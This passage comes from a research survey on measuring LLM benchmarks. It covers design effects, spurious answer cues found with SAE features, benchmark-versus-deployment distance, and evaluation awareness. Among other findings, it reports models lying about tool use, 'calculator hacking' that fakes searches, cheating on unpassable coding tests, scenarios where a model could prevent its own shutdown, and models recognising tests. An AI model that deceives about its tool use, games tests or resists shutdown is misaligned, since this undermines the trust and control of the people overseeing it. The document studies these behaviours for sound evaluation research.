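| Control codes | Mamba | 0.31 (0.22–0.40) | 0.32 (0.31–0.32) | 0.26 (0.24–0.28) |
| Control codes | Pythia | 0.21 (0.13–0.28) | 0.23 (0.23–0.24) | 0.24 (0.24–0.24) |
| Repeated word | Mamba | 0.59 (0.54–0.65) | 0.59 (0.59–0.59) | 0.58 (0.56–0.60) |
| Repeated word | Pythia | 0.70 (0.65–0.75) | 0.70 (0.69–0.71) | 0.67 (0.64–0.69) |

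Grouping shrank the gap between the models on the control-code attacks from 10 points to 2. On the other two sets, it moved the estimates by no more than 2 points. The grouped model's prediction errors on held-out prompts were also 4% to 73% smaller than those of the simpler methods.

The corrected intervals are narrower than the ordinary ones, which is surprising for a method meant to remove false certainty. They are narrower because the Bayesian intervals mostly cover uncertainty about results on the prompts actually in the test, which 25 runs measure quite precisely. The ordinary interval treats those prompts as a sample and allows for the chance that other prompts would have given a different result. Grouping usually widens the Bayesian interval, as expected, but all the Bayesian intervals are too narrow for predicting how the models would do on a new set of attacks.

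The estimates also depend on who groups the prompts. When people sorted the control-code prompts by hand, Mamba's rate fell further, to 0.20, and Pythia's was 0.23, so the order of the two models reversed.

Llewellyn and colleagues report that standard methods overestimate the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The prior in their method sets the expected number of groups at about half the number of prompts, so a factor near 2 would be weak evidence about the data. But they also tried other priors, and only very strong ones changed the results.

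The assumption that a model is equally likely to succeed on every prompt in a group is harder to defend for reasoning tests. For example, grouping the two near-identical puzzles about Ann and Bob would average their results and hide the difference.

### The design effect

Survey researchers have a simpler correction that takes the groups as given. They measure how alike the results within a group are by the *intraclass correlation*, $\rho$, which is roughly the share of the variation in results that lies between groups. At 0, two items from the same group are no more alike than any other two. At 1, every item in a group gives the same result. If $n$ items come in groups of $m$, the *design effect* and the *effective sample size* are

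$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho \qquad\qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{DEFF}}$$

AdvBench is a set of 520 harmful requests used to test whether models refuse. If its requests came in groups of 10 with a within-group correlation $\rho$ of 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and the effective sample size would be 520 / 1.9, or about 274. The margin of error would be about 1.38 (√1.9) times as wide as one calculated by treating all 520 requests as independent.

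This matters most when a model passes every item. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that if a model gave no harmful replies to 520 independent requests, its true rate of harmful replies would be below 0.57% with 95% confidence. With 274 requests, the limit would rise to about 1.1%. Kaur warns that substituting the smaller number is only approximate, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the chance of harm vary between groups.

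Running the same prompt several times creates groups too. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a model from 2023. Anthropic sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a harmful one. This is enough to estimate that between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts can produce a harmful reply. It isn't enough to calculate what share of the 1,640 replies were harmful, which is what users would experience, and it would be a mistake to treat those replies as independent. For one of the four prompts, about half of the replies were harmful.

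### When similar items give unrelated results

The formula needs $\rho$, and $\rho$ has to come from results, because items with similar text can have unrelated results.

For items from a common source, $\rho$ can be high or close to zero. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, compared two benchmarks. GSM-Symbolic makes many versions of each grade-school problem by filling a template with new names and numbers. For the small mathematics model that Qiu tested, $\rho$ within a template was about 0.74. In SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks, the median $\rho$ within a software project was 0.034 across 129 AI systems. This was partly because some projects have harder tasks, and the median fell to 0.012 once Qiu allowed for difficulty.

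Qiu also drew many small tests from each benchmark to see how much the scores varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 points for 100 GSM-Symbolic problems from 100 templates and 9.2 points for 100 problems from 10 templates. The ordinary 95% interval stayed the same width, so it contained the score on the full collection in only 51% of the 10-template draws. Concentrating 40 SWE-bench tasks in two projects raised the standard deviation much less, from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

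The questions in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment, come from a limited number of rules, with about 45 questions per rule. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) grouped MMLU-Pro questions by the benchmark's 14 subjects and examined the differences between models with neighbouring ranks.

| Benchmark | Items that form a group | Items per group | $\rho$ | Design effect |
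|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DiagnosticIQ* | Questions from one rule | 45 | 0.90 | 40 |
| GSM-Symbolic, 10 templates | Versions of one template | 10 | 0.74 | 7.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2 projects | Tasks from one project | 20 | 0.037 | 1.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions in one subject | 859 | 0.001 | 1.9 |

With a design effect of 40, DiagnosticIQ's more than 5,000 questions are equivalent to about 130 independent ones, too few to separate the three leading models. A tiny $\rho$ can still matter when the groups are large, as in MMLU-Pro. The MMLU-Pro figures are medians over nine pairs of models. For one pair, the design effect was 31.5 because the gap between the two models came mainly from a few subjects. The effective sample size therefore depends on the models being compared as well as on the items.

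*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that accounting for repeated prompts made practically no difference to the margins of error in Chatbot Arena votes, because few prompts recur.

The formula can fit well even when the extra variation in scores comes from the mix of subjects and difficulty levels rather than from repeated problems. Qiu grouped MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, by subject and difficulty. When each draw took problems from only 12 of the 35 groups, the scores varied 2.87 times as much as the baseline, close to the 3.14 that the formula predicted. The draws differed in their mix of subjects and levels, and the extra variation disappeared once Qiu kept that mix fixed. An auditor should fix the intended balance of topics and difficulty before measuring $\rho$ for whatever groups remain.

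### Features that occur together unexpectedly

Finding spurious cues is harder, because nobody knows in advance which property of the text to check. Jiang and colleagues search for pairs of SAE features that appear in the same texts more often than they should. They score each pair by *normalised pointwise mutual information*, or NPMI. If $P(i)$ is the share of texts with feature $i$, and $P(i,j)$ the share with both $i$ and $j$, then

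$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln\dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\ln P(i,j)}$$

The score is 1 if the features always appear together, 0 if they are independent, and approaches −1 if they never appear together. Suppose two features each appear in 10% of items. If they were independent, they would appear together in 1% of items. If they appear together in 8%, the score is ln(0.08 / 0.01) / −ln(0.08) = 2.08 / 2.53, or about 0.82.

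Most high NPMI scores are uninteresting because they come from related features, such as "dog" and "pet", that naturally occur together. The team therefore embeds the feature labels and keeps only pairs whose labels have little in common, for example those with an NPMI above 0.6 and a label similarity below 0.2. This filter depends on accurate labels. Rare features can also score high by chance. Two features that appear only twice in 1,000 items, both times together, get a perfect score of 1, and a dictionary of 65,536 features has over two billion pairs in which this could happen.

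The researchers tested the method on three odd combinations: Croatian full of emojis, baseball rules in slang, and conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. For each, they planted ten texts among 990 ordinary ones. The features recovered all three combinations. A language model given the same texts found them only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts. In a larger collection, the researchers gave the model ten batches of 1,000 texts, 1% of which were planted. It found the baseball pattern in all ten batches but the Croatian pattern in only one.

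The comparison somewhat favours the features, because the researchers identified the right pairs by searching the labels for words such as "Croatian" and "emoji". An auditor who didn't know what to look for would have to pick them out of a long list.

Jiang and colleagues also checked pairs of features found in real text by having a language model judge whether each feature was present. Their pairs generally did better on this check than those from other methods. In a set of internet comments, offensive language tended to appear with mentions of race, gender and religion. In the Pile, question-and-answer text tended to appear with software, because the collection includes a lot of text from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

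#### The Tulu 3 case

One such pair led to a prediction about how a model would behave. Tulu 3 is an open model that the Allen Institute for AI made by further training Llama 3.1 8B. Jiang and colleagues examined 10,000 of its training examples and found that features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a notation for formulas) in the prompts were correlated with features for "hope" in the replies. When they read the examples, they saw that many answers to mathematical problems contained "I hope it is correct". A language model used to search the same data for correlations did not find this one.

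The team compared the prompts that led to this sentence with other prompts and identified five properties that might trigger it. They wrote new prompts that varied these properties and gave them to Tulu 3. The model produced the sentence, especially when a problem had several parts and involved a character, and it also did so for some programming questions with those properties. Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B never produced the sentence.

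This is good evidence that a feature correlation can reveal something a model has learned, because the researchers tested a prediction on new prompts. The sentence also had a known source, an instruction to the model that wrote the training examples. But the sentence is a harmless habit of wording, and the study did not examine whether it affected any benchmark score.

### Cues inside test sets

Unlike a correlation in training data, which a model can learn from, a correlation in a test set distorts a score only if the tested model already responds to the cue. The distortion can therefore differ between models. *UNMASK* (2026) found ten candidate cues in MNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and tested whether two older language models relied on them. BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six.

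There is plenty of evidence that multiple-choice tests contain cues to the right answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the right option without seeing the question.

| Benchmark | Accuracy from the options alone | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 83% | 50% |
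| GoldenSwag (completing descriptions of everyday events) | 93% | 25% |
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |

Small embedding models trained in the same way also did better than chance. This is one of the few uses of embeddings to find cues in test sets, but it doesn't show what the cues are or whether ordinary models use them. Without the special training, the same small model got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

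Repeated items can make spurious cues look stronger than they are. When a benchmark had no training set, Chandak and colleagues trained on half of the test items and tested on the rest, so near-copies could end up in both halves. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) measured this effect on VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of rooms in videos. A simple classifier that never saw the videos scored 43.0 with a random split and 38.8 when all the questions about a scene were kept in the same part of the split. Most of the cue remained, but part of the 43.0 came from repeated scenes.

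A model that picks the right answer without seeing the question may be using the knowledge being tested rather than a cue in the options. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could choose the can because it is the only drink. It could also infer that the question is probably about recycling, and then use what it knows about recycling to answer it.

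The team asked models to guess the missing question, and counted a shortcut only if the guess was wrong. On TruthfulQA, this cut the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%. Across 12 benchmarks, ten models were on average no more accurate on items with shortcuts than on the rest, and removing those items left the ranking unchanged. Removing items with at least two writing errors, such as unclear wording or implausible options, moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. Language models made these judgements, and agreed with people on 82% of the shortcut decisions.

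#### What SAE features have contributed

There is much less evidence from SAE features about test sets than about training data. No published study appears to have used these features to find a cue in a language benchmark, remove it, and show that models' scores changed. The closest attempt is the small experiment by Bohacek and colleagues with names in a single logic problem.

Other work suggests that spurious cues can distort scores. Jiang and colleagues mention a feature that could distinguish human from AI writing in one dataset but mainly responded to full stops and other punctuation. A detector that relied on it might fail on text with different punctuation. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) looks for spurious cues in chest X-rays. It uses an AI model to rate SAE features from 0, for real evidence of a collapsed lung, to 10, for a spurious cue.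 A typical spurious cue is a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat the condition, so a classifier could learn to detect the treatment instead.

Work on training data has gone further. In Goodfire's *predictive data debugging*, researchers examined the concepts in Dolci, a dataset of about 260,000 pairs of better and worse replies used to train the OLMo models. They report that training on Dolci or Tulu 3's preference data improved general performance but made models less robust to some harmful requests.

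Jiang and colleagues' correlation search would also need changing before it could find answer cues. In a multiple-choice test, it should compare a feature of an *option* with whether that option is right. Suppose each question has four options, and a feature is active in 10% of all options. If 80% of the options with the feature are right, a model that noticed this would gain a large advantage. But the NPMI is only ln(0.08 / 0.025) / −ln(0.08), or 0.46, which is below the team's cut-off of 0.6. Even if every option with the feature were right, the NPMI would reach only 0.60. A better guide is the share of options with the feature that are right, which is 80% in this example, compared with 25% by chance.

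Misleading labels can hide a cue as well. An auditor who found a "reasoning" feature in the right options might take it as a sign that the benchmark tests reasoning, when the feature responds only to a word such as "wait", one of the examples in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

### Testing a suspected cue

Whatever method suggests a cue, the auditor has to change the cue and run the model again. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) gives a small example. A model could answer one question from the options alone because one option was unlike the others. After the researchers made the options more alike, the model could no longer do this.

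Suppose an audit finds a cluster of 80 questions in which the right option usually ends with a qualification such as "in most cases". The auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on the original questions. Say it solves 64.
2. Remove the qualification from the right options, check that they are still right, and run the model again. Say it now solves 48.
3. Make an equally large but irrelevant edit to the original questions, to see how much any change of wording matters. Say the model solves 62.
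4. Add the qualification to a wrong option. If the model starts to choose that option, it is responding to the phrase itself.

The difference between the second and third results implies that the cue accounts for about 14 correct answers. In a benchmark of 1,000 questions, that is 1.4 percentage points, enough to change the order of two models with close scores but not to explain a high score. If the 80 questions come from eight templates, the auditor should compare results template by template, since the design effect applies here too.

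Some cues are part of the multiple-choice format, so removing them means changing the format. Chandak and colleagues removed the options, had models write their own answers, and used another language model to compare these with the correct ones. On difficult MATH problems, this grading agreed almost perfectly with an exact check of the answers (0.97, where 1 is perfect), while multiple-choice results for the same model agreed poorly (0.26). The rankings of several models also changed on other benchmarks. Not all of the difference comes from cues, because writing an answer is harder than recognising one.

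*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, varying whether the models saw options and when they could reason. Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to performance without options as long as the models reasoned before seeing the options. An auditor can therefore test for this kind of cue by keeping the questions and options the same and changing only the order in which the model receives them.

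Deleting suspect questions is easier than editing them, but it also changes the test's length, difficulty and mix of topics. To account for this, Balepur and colleagues compared each cleaned benchmark with 100 random selections of the same size. Deletion can also create new cues, so the cleaned version needs its own check. GoldenSwag is a subset of an older benchmark, HellaSwag, and its makers chose the questions partly to make them harder to answer from the options alone. Yet when Chandak and colleagues trained a classifier to choose answers without the questions, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

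## How test sets compare with deployment traffic

A benchmark with no repeated items or giveaway cues can still consist of requests that nobody makes. That isn't a flaw in a test of graduate chemistry, but developers also use benchmark scores to claim that a model will be useful or safe once people are using it. Those claims depend on how the test items compare with *deployment traffic*, the requests a model receives from real users and systems.

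The mix of requests alone can change a score. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared machine-written and real questions for systems that answer by looking up pages. The machine-written questions were spread over the whole collection, while real users kept asking about a few things, such as class schedules and exam deadlines. A system that ignores the question and always returns the five most requested pages scores 0.545 on the real questions and 0.233 on the machine-written ones.

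### Measuring the distance

A comparison has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of benchmark items and a sample of requests from the traffic.
2. Encode both with the same reader, which can be an embedding model, a model with an SAE, or a language model that assigns labels.
3. Calculate the distance between the two sets.
4. Find the clusters, labels or features that account for it.

If the reader sorts texts into clusters, a common choice for the third step is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. Let $p_k$ be the share of benchmark items in cluster $k$, $q_k$ the share of user requests, and $m_k$ the average of the two. Then

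$$\text{JS} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k\left(p_k\log_2\frac{p_k}{m_k} + q_k\log_2\frac{q_k}{m_k}\right)$$

The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no cluster in common. (Some researchers report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance.) Since it is a sum over clusters, it also provides the fourth step, as this invented example shows:

| Cluster | Share of benchmark | Share of traffic | Contribution to the divergence |
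|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 80% | 40% | 0.049 |
| Writing | 20% | 40% | 0.025 |
| Personal advice | 0% | 20% | 0.100 |

The total divergence is about 0.17. Programming has the largest difference in share, but more than half of the divergence comes from personal advice, which the benchmark lacks. Two random halves of the same traffic would also differ slightly, so an auditor should calculate the divergence between them and use it as the baseline.

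The measured distance between a test set and deployment traffic depends on the embedding model. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) measured 252 small datasets with seven embedding models. The same one of two data-generation methods scored higher for realistic content under all seven, but the scores varied, and small models built for search gave systematically different ones. Distances are therefore better evidence of which benchmark is closer to traffic than of how close each one is. An auditor can check the ranking by repeating the comparison with different methods, as *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) does with three embedding models and three clustering methods. Comparisons based on SAE features need the same care, because an SAE trained on chat logs will describe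 chats in more detail than exam questions.

### Safety benchmarks and ordinary chats

In July 2026, Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Kaur encoded the texts with TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives rare words more weight, and with MiniLM, a small embedding model.

| Average similarity | TF-IDF | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|
| Among benchmark prompts | 0.18 | 0.19 |
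| Between benchmark prompts and user queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The benchmark prompts are more than three times as similar to one another as they are to user queries. Two measures of the distance between whole sets also separate the benchmarks from the queries. The two benchmarks are about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as they are from the user queries (0.014 to 0.020), which fits poorly with Kaur's description of them as partially redundant.

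The similarity figures show that the benchmarks are narrow, but not that they are far from real use. Five hundred baking questions written by real users would also resemble one another more than they resemble a mixture of chats. Kaur doesn't report how similar the user queries are to one another, which would help in interpreting the figures. If that similarity is also about 0.055, benchmark prompts are as close to user queries, on average, as user queries are to one another.

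Kaur's main argument, which doesn't depend on these measurements, is that a perfect benchmark result puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in deployment unless something links the benchmark's prompts to those in deployment. For example, a model that gives harmful replies only late in long conversations would pass any test made of single prompts, but could still fail often in a service where most conversations are long.

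Kaur also notes a limitation of the comparison. LMSYS-Chat-1M samples ordinary use, whereas real traffic also includes deliberate attacks, some of them encoded, disguised as role-play or written in other languages. AdvBench and HarmBench could be far from ordinary chats but close to real attacks, as their designers intended. Testing this would require a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of none and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

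### Topic, intent and form

To find out what users want that a benchmark leaves out, researchers usually have a language model label the test set and the deployment traffic with the same categories, because they can't tell this from embedding distances.

Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026), in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, label each question by *topic* (what it is about), *intent* (what the user wants done, such as looking up a fact or getting advice) and *form* (the kind of answer expected, such as a list or a paragraph). Each question gets up to three labels of each kind in order of relevance, weighted 3:2:1 if there are three. The researchers add up the weights to give each dataset a profile over 25 topics, 38 intents and 38 forms, then compare profiles by cosine similarity.

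One study compared ClimaQA, a benchmark of 3,083 questions that language models generated from textbooks, with 6,070 real questions about climate change from WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and a French question-answering service. The three sources of real questions had very similar topic profiles, with similarity scores of 0.94 to 0.98. Atmospheric science's share of ClimaQA was about 63 percentage points larger than its share of the real questions, while climate policy and the energy transition were almost absent from the benchmark. About 60% of ClimaQA was fact lookup, some 40 percentage points more than among the real questions, where users more often wanted advice or help with writing. ClimaQA's questions also called for short or multiple-choice answers, while users wanted paragraphs and lists.

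The most informative comparison was limited to atmospheric science. The questions still differed in intent and form, so adding policy questions to ClimaQA in its present style would not close the gap. However, the study covers only one benchmark, and ClimaQA is meant to test graduate-level climate science. It may do that well and still be a poor guide to how a model answers the public.

Miller and Tang (2025) found similar gaps in a broader comparison, *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*. They derived six capabilities from a survey of Danish workers and checked them against records of over four million prompts to Anthropic's Claude. The 100 most common work tasks made up just over half of this use. Weighted by use, 65.1% of it involved technical assistance and 58.9% involved reviewing work, such as correcting homework or commenting on the tone of an email. Generating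 text came to 25.5%, summarising and finding information to 16.6% each, and structuring data to 4.0%. The shares overlap because a task can need several capabilities. Miller and Tang found no widely adopted benchmark for reviewing work or structuring data.

The gap in reviewing work results partly from how they counted. They let each task have several capabilities but assigned each benchmark only to the one it tests most directly. For example, they say correcting errors in existing software involves both technical assistance and reviewing work. SWE-bench tests that task but counts only as technical assistance. The finding is more convincing for reviewing prose, because there was no such benchmark to miscount.

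The most recent comparison, *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026), covers programming. It sampled 20,000 sessions with coding agents from June and July 2026, identified 14,603 as about code, and labelled those with a taxonomy of 171 categories. SWE-bench concentrated on debugging much more heavily than the real sessions did. This agrees with the narrow range of projects that Bohacek and colleagues found in SWE-bench, although they compared the benchmark with a dictionary of SAE features rather than with what people ask for.

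### The format trap

Exam questions and chat messages are formatted differently, so a method that compares activations may detect little besides formatting. Devbunova (2026) tested this in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* using probes meant to distinguish tests from deployment.

The experiment covered all four combinations of prompt source (test or deployment) and format (benchmark or casual). The test prompts in benchmark format came from MMLU, GSM8K and ARC. The deployment prompts in casual format were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, matched to the test prompts in length. For deployment prompts in benchmark format, Devbunova had a language model rewrite ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The casual test prompts were opening lines from MuTual, a test built on dialogues. The probes read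 the activation at the last token in Llama 3.1 8B.

The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe labelled as tests, using layer 24:

| Probe's training data | Tests, benchmark format | Tests, casual format | Deployment, casual format | Deployment, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-format tests and casual deployment only | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

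The first probe classifies the kinds of prompt it was trained on almost perfectly. But it labels 94.5% of real users' requests as tests when they are put in benchmark format, and it misses every casual test prompt. Rewriting users' requests in an academic tone, without a benchmark layout, has almost no effect, so the probe is responding to structure rather than style. The results are similar at every layer reported.

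Training on all four kinds of prompt cut the error to 7.2%, and Devbunova concludes that this probe learned the difference between evaluation and deployment. But the 7.2% comes from held-out prompts in the same four collections, so the probe may simply have learned to recognise ShareGPT and MuTual. It labelled none of the prompts in AdvBench or HarmBench as tests, which suggests that it had not learned to detect tests in general. The experiment also used only one model and linear probes.

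Layout can affect audits regardless of what the second probe learned. If it is this easy to read from activations, it can contribute to any distance calculated from them, especially at the last token. A large distance between MMLU and a chat log might mean that users ask about different subjects, or only that their prompts don't contain numbered options.

An auditor can separate differences in format from differences in subject matter or difficulty by rewriting a sample of the traffic in the benchmark's format and measuring the distance again. If the distance falls from 0.40 to 0.10, most of it was due to format, and only the remaining 0.10 can be due to subject matter or difficulty. With SAE features, the auditor can instead leave out the features for lettered options and answer fields, provided that the labels are accurate. The report should still include the part due to format, because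 a question with four options doesn't test whether a model can write the paragraph of advice that some users want.

### Predicting behaviour from past conversations

The main reason to match traffic is that it should make predictions about deployment more accurate. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this at OpenAI. Their method has five steps:

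1. Sample recent conversations with an existing model at random, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have a language model grade the replies for each known kind, and use the resulting rates as predictions.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare.

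The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They excluded business customers, API traffic, the coding tool Codex and conversations with attached files, so the sample covers only part of real use.

The main comparison was with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which are real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave, so they are far from typical. To turn scores on them into rates, the team fitted a line to the results of three earlier models. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4 as incidents per 100,000 replies. Challenging Prompts exist only for disallowed content, which is covered in the first three rows.

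| Misbehaviour | Predicted by simulation | Predicted from Challenging Prompts | Observed | Rate for the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 18.6 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 53.9 | 110.2 | 88.7 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | – | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | – | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | – | 35.2 | 11.0 |

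Over three successive releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and Challenging Prompts correctly predicted 7. When smaller changes are included, simulation was right about 20 of 27 and Challenging Prompts about 16.

A much simpler method, assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, gave predictions that were no worse overall than simulation's. The team had hypothesized in advance that simulation would do better, but found no support for this. Simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate of misbehavior changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about, but in only 3 of the other 9.

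The largest error was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something; the prediction was about 21 times too low. To find the source of such errors, the team also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment, which removed any mismatch between old and new prompts. Most of the largest errors remained because the simulation differed from the live product, for example in how its tools respond. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Once the prompts are recent and real, reproducing the system around the model may therefore help more than making the prompts more representative.

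### Public chats as a substitute

Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's logs, so the same researchers repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. Only the source of the prompts changed, so the comparison tests whether prompts closer to deployment traffic give better predictions. Predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average with WildChat and 1.75 with recent traffic. The WildChat simulation also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

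A companion article, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), extended the comparison to five models and 19 categories. The correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11. So if the WildChat estimate is 10 incidents per 100,000 replies, the true rate could plausibly be 1 or 100. The predictions are accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones, but not to decide whether a rate is acceptable.

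The errors were largest where use has changed most. They were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to agents that use tools as for the other categories. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

This supports the idea that closer prompts give better predictions, but it compares only two sources. No one appears to have shown that prediction error falls as embedding or feature distance falls. Researchers could test this by measuring the distance from several chat logs to current traffic, running the simulation with each, and checking whether the errors rise with distance. Until someone does, a distance between a benchmark and traffic is a reason to investigate, but it can't be used to estimate how wrong the benchmark will be.

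A test set's closeness to deployment traffic seems to matter less for ranking models than for estimating rates. When Li and colleagues selected WildChat prompts for difficulty, the resulting model rankings matched human rankings better than those from random prompts, even though the random prompts were more typical of the log. Many ordinary requests do little to separate models because every model can handle them.

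Sheahan and Carroll found something similar for safety. They compared a ranking of models on WildChat with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool in which a language model invents situations that might lead another model to deceive people or resist oversight. The two sets of prompts are very different, yet the rankings of the 11 models included in both had a correlation of 0.97. The WildChat ranking may reflect a general tendency that also affects behaviour in serious situations, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as poor judgement about what to refuse. The researchers don't know which explanation is right, and a correlation across models of different quality can't distinguish between them.

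### Whether a test looks like a test

Realistic test prompts also matter because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each was an evaluation or real use. In each of six groups of ordinary evaluations, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as evaluations. It gave the same label to 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones. Its reasoning relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

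Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, checked whether Claude Opus 4.6 thinks about being tested while it answers, which is different from recognising a test when asked. They trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They then sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the description of any token's activation mentioned being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts were flagged. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own output. Of 50 real coding sessions, two were flagged, and both were about designing evaluations.

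They then rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. A chemistry question with four lettered options, for example, became a message from somebody who had made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. Signs of awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several of the differences were too small to distinguish from noise. The problems themselves stayed the same, so format affects the tested model as well as the auditor's probe.

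#### The realism win rate

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures a test's realism by showing a language model pairs of transcripts, one from the test and one from real use, and asking which is more realistic. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the model picks the test transcript. A test that is indistinguishable from real use would score about 50%.

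They applied it to 50 Petri audits in which a model had to fix code that could not pass its tests, to see whether it would cheat. The win rate was 4.6% when Petri invented the surroundings and 32.8% when it could use real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The rate of cheating did not change significantly, so the less realistic tests had not been misleading in this case. The researchers call this preliminary, and a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it is or isn't being tested.

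Some situations look like tests no matter how realistic an auditor makes the surroundings. In a scenario where a model could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate was close to zero even with real resources. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and combining the rewrite with real resources raised it to 19.3%. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also rated real but harmful WildChat conversations as less realistic than real coding sessions. A low win rate can therefore reflect a rare or alarming situation rather than a badly made test.

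The measure proved fragile in later tests. Judges were more likely to call a transcript realistic if it came second in the pair. Moving the test transcript from first to second place raised its win rate by 30 to 43 points with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and by 7 to 9 points with the more capable Opus 4.5. The results also depended on whether judges compared transcripts in pairs. When they scored each transcript separately out of 10, every real transcript scored higher than every artificial one, which implies a win rate of zero for the artificial transcripts. In pairs, the same artificial transcripts won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 and 4% to 7% with Opus 4.5.

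These tests used only ten artificial and ten real transcripts, but an order effect that large makes a figure such as 32.8% hard to interpret by itself. The rise from 4.6% is more trustworthy, provided order was handled the same way in both conditions. An auditor should show every pair in both orders and also report individual scores.

### What happens after the prompts are chosen

A benchmark can take its prompts straight from users and still not test what users experience. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that what a benchmark measures depends on how it is built and scored. Two trained coders rated benchmarks from 0 (absent) to 2 (explicitly measured) on eight aspects of working with a person, including asking for clarification, remembering earlier messages and helping the user check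 an answer.

The main example is Arena-Hard, which takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena received partial credit for clarification, memory, shared understanding and realistic work, but Arena-Hard received it only for realistic work. An embedding comparison could find the two sets of prompts very close and miss this difference, because it comes from how the benchmarks are run. In Chatbot Arena, people hold a conversation and vote on it, while in Arena-Hard a model answers once and another model grades the reply.

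Arena-Hard doesn't isolate the effect of scoring, because it also removed conversations with several turns. WildBench is a clearer example. Its tasks come from over a million real conversations and include up to five turns of history, but it scores a single reply against a checklist. It received partial credit for memory and realistic work and none for the other six aspects. These ratings also depend on the choice of aspects, which come mainly from research on human-computer interaction. A benchmark of factual accuracy doesn't need to score most of them.

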